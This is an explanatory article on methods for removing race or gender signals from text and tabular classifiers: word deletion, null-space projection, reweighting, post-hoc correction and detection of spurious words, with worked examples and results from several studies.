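Suppose 50 working models have an average accuracy of 81% in California and 76% in Alabama. Their accuracies vary by a standard deviation of 1 point in California and 2 points in Alabama, with no relation between the two, so R² is 0. Now add 50 collapsed models that predict a low income for everyone. Each is 62% accurate in California and 69% accurate in Alabama, because those are the shares of people with low incomes. On a plot of accuracy in the two states, a line from their shared point to the middle of the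 working models' cluster fits the data well, and R² rises to about 0.86. Yet accuracy in California still doesn't help in choosing among the working models for use in Alabama.

Mattioli and colleagues found this effect in the test with 125 collapsed models. R² was higher for the embeddings than for the raw columns, even though the models that still worked did not fall close to a line. Plotting macro F1 instead of accuracy did not help, because the collapsed models still shared a single point. A developer can avoid the mistake by counting each model's positive and negative predictions before calculating R². The same check is useful for fairness tests, since a collapsed model has no gaps between groups.

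Changing the language model behind the embeddings can also cause a collapse. A network trained on e5 embeddings predicted a low income for almost everyone in California when the researchers gave it embeddings from the other three language models. The numbers in the new embeddings had different meanings, so developers who switch language models need to retrain the classifier.

### Why the two studies differ

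Zeng and colleagues chose each model's settings by its macro F1 on 32 labelled rows from the new place, half of them positive. A collapsed model would score only 33% on those rows, so this selection would usually reject it. Mattioli and colleagues counted every combination of settings, including those a developer would discard after a simple check. When they used the earlier study's best settings with e5 embeddings, the network did not collapse.

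The two studies are therefore compatible. Embeddings can improve accuracy in a new place if a developer tunes the classifier for them, but settings that worked on the original columns may fail. Zeng and colleagues' selection method also needs labels from the new place, which may take years to collect for outcomes such as loan default.

Neither study isolates the effect of a protected attribute. California and Puerto Rico differ in ethnicity and language, but also in wages, industries and the share of people with high incomes. The researchers did not vary the link between group and label while holding the rest constant, or report accuracy separately by race or gender. Their rows came from census columns and contained no free text. Researchers could test whether embeddings make a model rely more on group membership by resampling one table, as Landeiro and Culotta did with tweets, and comparing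 models trained on the raw columns with models trained on embeddings of the same rows.

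## What happens when the group signal is removed from text

A developer who suspects that a text field reveals race or gender has four main options: delete words from the text, erase group information from the embedding, change the training so that suspect words count less, or correct the predictions. Each option can affect the model's accuracy, the gaps between groups and how well someone could still infer a person's group. Few experiments measure all three, and many use only the text of online comments or reviews, with no structured features.

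### Deleting words

To remove a group signal from text, a developer lists the words that carry it, deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder, and trains the model on the result. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, tested this on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They trained two logistic regressions on 500 labelled comments each, one with 17 identity terms, including "gay", "Chinese" and "male", left in and the other with those terms replaced by placeholders.

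Deletion lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also narrowed the difference in accuracy between comments that mentioned the best- and worst-classified identity terms, from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among harmless ones.

The effects were largest for comments containing "gay". The share of harmless comments the model classified correctly rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of toxic comments it caught fell by 40 points. People who mention being gay would have fewer comments wrongly flagged, but more of the insults aimed at them would get through.

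Some of the lost accuracy may reflect label bias. The raters marked the phrase "username is gay" as toxic, for example, so a model that learned to agree with them scores better on the test. In other comments, though, the identity term does determine whether the remark is an insult.

The experiment did not test whether someone could infer the deleted terms from the rest of the comment. In the nursing notes and biographies described earlier, the words left after similar deletions still predicted race or gender.

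### When the other features already determine the label

Khani and Liang show that when a model has more features than training rows, removing a group signal can lower accuracy even if the legitimate features fully determine the label and the signal adds no information. Having more features than rows is common with text, because a few thousand notes can contain tens of thousands of different words.

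In that situation, many sets of weights fit the training rows perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. In their example, three legitimate features determine the label y, and a spurious feature s depends on the same three:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training row has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. It contains no information about the effects of z₂ and z₃.

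Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of 0. The sum of squares is 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which fits the row equally well and has a sum of squares of only 2. Training therefore favours using s even though the model doesn't need it. Substituting the formula for s shows what this model predicts:

ŷ = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The features z₂ and z₃ never varied in training. The model's estimate of their effects comes from the spurious feature, and it is right for z₂ but wrong for z₃.

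| New case (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True label | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's commentary and a summary by the Stanford AI Lab reverse the two groups, but the weights they give imply the predictions above.)

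The same reasoning applies to any feature that did not vary in training. If the feature's true weight is θ, its weight in the formula for s is β, and the model gives s a weight of w, then the error in the model's weight for the feature is θ without s and θ − wβ with s. Removing s does harm when wβ is closer to θ than zero is.

More varied training data reduces the problem, because the model can then learn the true weights directly. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the difference in accuracy between models with and without the spurious feature s shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang prove that even when the data is balanced so that s does not correlate with the label, removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features.

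They also tested which groups lose accuracy in practice, using photographs of celebrities. The model predicted whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was a column recording whether they wore earrings. Removing the column lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, who fitted the usual pattern, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for those with earrings alone, who did not.

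Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a second small example, the weight on one spurious feature rises from 2/3 to 1 when the other is removed. Similarly, with the biographies, a neural network gave more weight to the word "women" after the researchers deleted pronouns.

To recover the lost accuracy, Khani and Liang use the model with s to label additional cases, then train a model without s on those labels. In the linear setting, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, which it can do only by reconstructing s from the other features. With a protected attribute, this method could therefore preserve the group gaps even though the second model doesn't take the group as an input. In the photograph experiment, however, the gaps narrowed, and accuracy was 83.2%.

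### Erasing the attribute from an embedding

To remove gender from an embedding, a developer has to find the combinations of numbers that reveal it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative null-space projection. They first train a linear classifier to predict the group from an embedding x. The classifier computes w · x, a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and assigns a group according to the result. The null space of w contains all the embeddings for which this sum is zero. The method moves each embedding to the nearest point in the null space:

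Px = x − w(w · x) / (w · w)

Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers and w = (0.6, 0.8), so w · w = 1. For a woman with the embedding (2, 1), the sum is 2, and the projection moves her embedding to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For a man with the embedding (−1, −0.5), the sum is −1, and the projection moves his to (−0.4, 0.3). Both now lie on a line at right angles to w, where the sum is always zero, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. The projection also removes any other information that lay in the direction of w.

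A new classifier may still find the group in another direction, so the researchers train one on the projected embeddings, project again and repeat until a linear classifier does no better than guessing. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. The standard version of BERT produces embeddings of 768 numbers, so at least 468 dimensions remain after 300 rounds. Finally, the researchers retrain the last layer of the prediction model on the projected embeddings.

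They applied the method to the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, leaving names and pronouns in the text. The gap in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between men's and women's true positive rates across 28 occupations.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Word embeddings | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
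| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

With word embeddings, the correlation between the gap and women's share of an occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Deleting names and pronouns had left it higher, at 0.71, but with almost no loss of accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether gender could be recovered from a different dataset, the embeddings of individual words that lean male or female. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover the attribute does not prove that it is gone.

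A nonlinear model can predict the group even when a linear one cannot. Suppose removing the group signal leaves two numbers. In group A they are either both 1 or both −1, while in group B one is 1 and the other is −1. Each number is positive equally often in both groups, so a logistic regression gives both a weight of zero and predicts the group no better than chance. But their product is always 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a neural network can learn to use it.

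Erasure lowers accuracy more when the group and the label are closely linked. In another experiment, a model predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and the protected attribute was race, inferred from dialect. When half of the happy tweets were in African American English, projection lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the equal opportunity gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% were, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15.

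Some of this accuracy probably came from the shortcut, since the original model did better as the correlation grew. But 67% is well below the 76% that the model reached when dialect and mood were unrelated. So either the projection also erased some information about mood, or the model had learned less about mood because dialect was an easy substitute.

Fewer projections may do less damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of projection with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less, but the 35 rounds did better on a standard test of stereotyped associations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network to remove nonlinear signals too.

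Adversarial training instead tries to stop a model from learning the group in the first place. One network converts the text to an embedding, a second predicts the label from it, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict the group. The first network learns to minimise

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss,

where λ sets the importance of hiding the group. The adversary keeps learning to minimise its own loss. In an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg, which Ravfogel and colleagues describe, the adversary appeared to have been defeated, but new classifiers with the same design could often still extract the attribute. A developer therefore needs to test the finished embedding with newly trained classifiers of several kinds.

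### Making suspect words count less

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and alter the training. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, sort features into causal ones (C), spurious ones (S) and the rest (R), and penalise large weights in each set separately:

loss = prediction error + (λ_C/|C|) Σ w_C² + (λ_S/|S|) Σ w_S² + (λ_R/|R|) Σ w_R²

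Each sum runs over the weights w of the features in that set, and |C|, |S| and |R| are the numbers of features in the sets. A large λ_S pushes the weights of spurious features towards zero. In a model of film reviews, the weight of "Spielberg" fell from 0.874 to 0.290, and the weight of "interesting" rose from 0.576 to 0.712.

One law school admissions experiment treated gender and race as spurious features and test scores and grades as causal. The best model came close to equal opportunity and demographic parity for men and women without losing accuracy on the test set. But the table had no text, and if it had included essays, a model with a heavy penalty on the gender column could have shifted weight to words associated with gender. The penalty also doesn't change the data, so anyone could infer gender from them as easily as before.

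Another approach is to give some training rows more influence than others. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith reweighted the training data for two language tasks in which no single word should indicate the answer. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In a well-known dataset for this task, "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled as contradictions and in only 13 others.

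The researchers gave each example i a weight qᵢ and looked for weights that made every label equally common for each word:

Σ qᵢ (examples with word j and label y) / Σ qᵢ (examples with word j) = 1 / number of labels

They did this for thousands of words at once. No set of weights satisfied every equation exactly, but the average imbalance fell in three of four datasets, in one case from 0.154 to 0.047.

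They then trained new models on these three datasets and compared accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label and examples where it had an unusual one. A model that ignores the word should do equally well on both. Models trained on two of the datasets still did better on examples with the usual label (p < 0.00002). This also happened with models trained from scratch, so pretraining cannot be the only cause. Overall accuracy changed by about a point.

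Word pairs are one possible explanation. Reweighting individual words increased the average imbalance of word pairs in all three datasets, in one case from 0.059 to 0.122. In loan descriptions, for example, a developer could make "single" and "mother" each equally common in repaid and defaulted loans while "single mother" still appeared mostly in defaults. A model that reads words in context could then learn to associate the pair with default.

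Serrano and colleagues suggest that examples with unusual labels may be less varied or of lower quality, which would make them harder for any model. Their p-values show that a difference remained but not how large it was. None of their tasks involved protected attributes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can remain biased after the words in its training data are balanced.

### Correcting predictions afterwards

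The last option changes some of the model's predictions, using a different rule for each group, until the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It leaves the text and the training unchanged.

Suppose a model finds 80% of the positives in group A and 60% in group B, and wrongly flags 20% of the negatives in both. The developer can close this gap by making the predictions for group A worse. They keep a random two-thirds of those predictions and replace the rest with random answers that are positive 20% of the time. The true positive rate in group A falls to (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%, and the false positive rate stays at 20%.

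*Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of correction to a model that combined intensive care notes with vital signs and other measurements from MIMIC-III. The correction generally narrowed the gaps between racial groups and between insurance types, but reduced the AUC considerably. Part of that loss came from correcting yes-or-no predictions, which no longer rank patients by risk. Correcting probabilities instead led to a smaller loss of AUC, but also a smaller improvement in fairness.

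The correction needs each new patient's group. It also leaves the notes and the model's internal numbers unchanged, so it does nothing about recoverability.

They compared it with debiased clinical word embeddings. To make these, they listed sets of words such as "he" and "she", or "black", "caucasian", "asian" and "hispanics", calculated the directions that separate the words in each set, and subtracted those directions from the word embeddings. The table shows the AUC with ordinary and debiased embeddings.

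| Prediction | Notes only, ordinary → debiased | Notes and measurements, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.841 → 0.790 | 0.886 → 0.870 |
| 25 medical conditions (average) | 0.771 → 0.831 | 0.829 → 0.854 |

The improvement in predicting medical conditions may not come from removing bias, because the procedure also scales every word's embedding to the same length, which could affect accuracy by itself. The effects on fairness were also mixed. Debiasing narrowed the racial gaps in predictions of one condition, but in predictions of death it slightly widened the gap in true positive rates between insurance types. This last result is uncertain because the test set had only 33 patients who paid for their own care. About 11% of all test patients died, which would be roughly four deaths in that group.

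Chen and colleagues did not test whether race or gender remained detectable, but it probably did. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by word pairs such as "he" and "she", a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender association with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions that their method learned from data reduced the accuracy to 54.4%. Clinical notes pose another problem because "black" and "white" often describe stools or blood cells.

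### A correction that revealed the group

Some corrections make the group easier to infer. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a standard tool called Correlation Remover on eight datasets without free text. The tool adjusts each column until it has no linear correlation with the protected attribute. They then used two pretrained tabular models, TabPFN and TabICL, to predict the attribute from the adjusted tables. Both models were 99.9% or 100% accurate on every dataset.

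A column can still reveal gender after its correlation with gender has been removed. Suppose a column records whether someone owns a home (1) or not (0), and 50% of the men and 30% of the women own one. To equalise the averages, a tool subtracts 0.1 from every man's value and adds 0.1 to every woman's. Both groups now average 0.4, and the correlation is zero. But the men's values are now −0.1 or 0.9 and the women's are 0.1 or 1.1, so a single entry reveals a person's gender.

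The models also used this information. On a census table about income, the tool nearly doubled TabPFN's demographic parity gap.

Kenfack and colleagues found that adjusting only the training rows largely prevented this. The table shows how often TabPFN identified the group correctly.

| Table | No adjustment | Training and test rows adjusted | Only training rows adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.2% | 100% | 53.8% |
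| Public health insurance | 91.4% | 100% | 57.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.2% | 100% | 67.8% |
| German credit | 72.5% | 100% | 37.8% |

On the income table, this version also produced smaller group gaps than no adjustment. However, the test rows still contain all their original information. The model fails to find the group because it learned a pattern from the training rows that the test rows lack. Another model, trained on unadjusted rows, could still recover the group. On the credit table, reversing TabPFN's answers would make them right about 62% of the time.

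Selecting rows gave better results than changing columns. This method kept only the training rows whose group a classifier could not confidently predict. On the Adult census table, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points but also lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. It may not work well with long texts, because very few rows would qualify if the text revealed almost everyone's gender, as it did in the master's applications.

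### Finding the words that carry the signal

Deletion and reweighting both require the developer to know which words to target. If the table records the group, the developer can use a classifier to find the words that predict it, but still has to decide which of them are relevant to the label.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate part of this decision. For each word that strongly predicts the label, they look for sentences with nearly the same context but a different word, and calculate the average difference in the labels:

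τ = average of (label of the sentence with the word − label of its closest match)

In film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" closely matches "it's rare to see a movie that", but the first comes from a positive review and the second from a negative one. This suggests that "refreshing" matters to the label. In a similar match, replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" does not change the label.

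The researchers labelled 113 to 264 words per dataset by hand as genuine or spurious, then trained a second classifier on τ and measures of match quality. This classifier separated genuine from spurious words with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. Deleting the words it classified as spurious raised the first classifier's AUC by up to 0.2 for film reviews and 0.3 for book reviews on sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label. Performance fell by about 0.2 on sentences where they pointed to the right label.

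Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate more of the process in *UNMASK*. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another.

To test whether a trained model relies on a pattern in the text, the system uses one language model to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second to check the edit. It then measures how much the trained model's prediction changes. When people checked 100 of these edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

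This check matters because models do not always use a strong correlation in the data as a shortcut. On a task similar to the one with "nobody", BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the system on about 269,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of its ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered all but two, "male" and "female", of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. A simpler search for the single words most closely linked to toxicity found only insults.

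For each pattern, they selected equal numbers of comments with and without it for each label, and retrained BERT's last layer on them. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, but accuracy in the worst combination of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Other researchers had earlier reached 70.1% with the same method, using human annotations of the groups. But retraining with a list of insults that had passed the same statistical checks gave 68.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the identity terms.

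Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their patterns cannot express topic, style or other hidden signals, which were important in the nursing notes and college essays. Their edits can also change more than the intended pattern and often remove several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's influence. They did not test whether anyone could still infer the groups after retraining.

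### Hiding the attribute or supplying it

All of these methods raise the question of whether a model should have the protected attribute at all. Hiding it is simple, and an outsider can easily check that the column is missing. Hiding it can work when the other columns reveal little about the group, and it barely reduced accuracy in Höltgen and Oliver's experiments. If the labels record biased decisions, supplying the attribute makes it easier for the model to reproduce them.

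Giving the model the group attribute is most justified when the text already reveals the group, so that hiding the column achieves little, or when the same words mean different things in different groups. Developers also need the attribute to measure gaps between groups and to apply most of the corrections described here.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, offer a way to express the choice as a number. They argue that a model should give a feature its true effect on the label, which may not be zero. A rating such as "8/10" can mislead a model when a film review is otherwise negative, but it helps when the rest of the review is ambiguous. One version of their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

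λ × [f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ]²

Here f(X, 1) and f(X, 0) are the predictions with and without the feature when the rest of the text, X, stays the same, and τ is the effect the developer wants. Setting τ to zero makes the model ignore the feature. Setting it to the estimated true effect lets the model use the feature only as much as the evidence supports. On film reviews and toxic comments, the related method they recommend improved accuracy overall and on examples that break the usual correlation.

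However, the estimate comes from the recorded labels. If raters mark harmless comments as toxic because they contain "gay", the estimated effect of the word will include their prejudice. Bansal and Sharma allow the developer to set τ to zero when the labels are biased or fairness requires it, but their method cannot identify when that is the case.

A compromise is to use the attribute in training but not in individual predictions. Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment does this by averaging over the groups, and null-space projection needs group labels only to find the directions to remove. Neither method is possible if nobody recorded the attribute. A developer could estimate it from names or other text, but Kenfack and colleagues warn that predicting sensitive attributes may be illegal in some countries, even to reduce bias.
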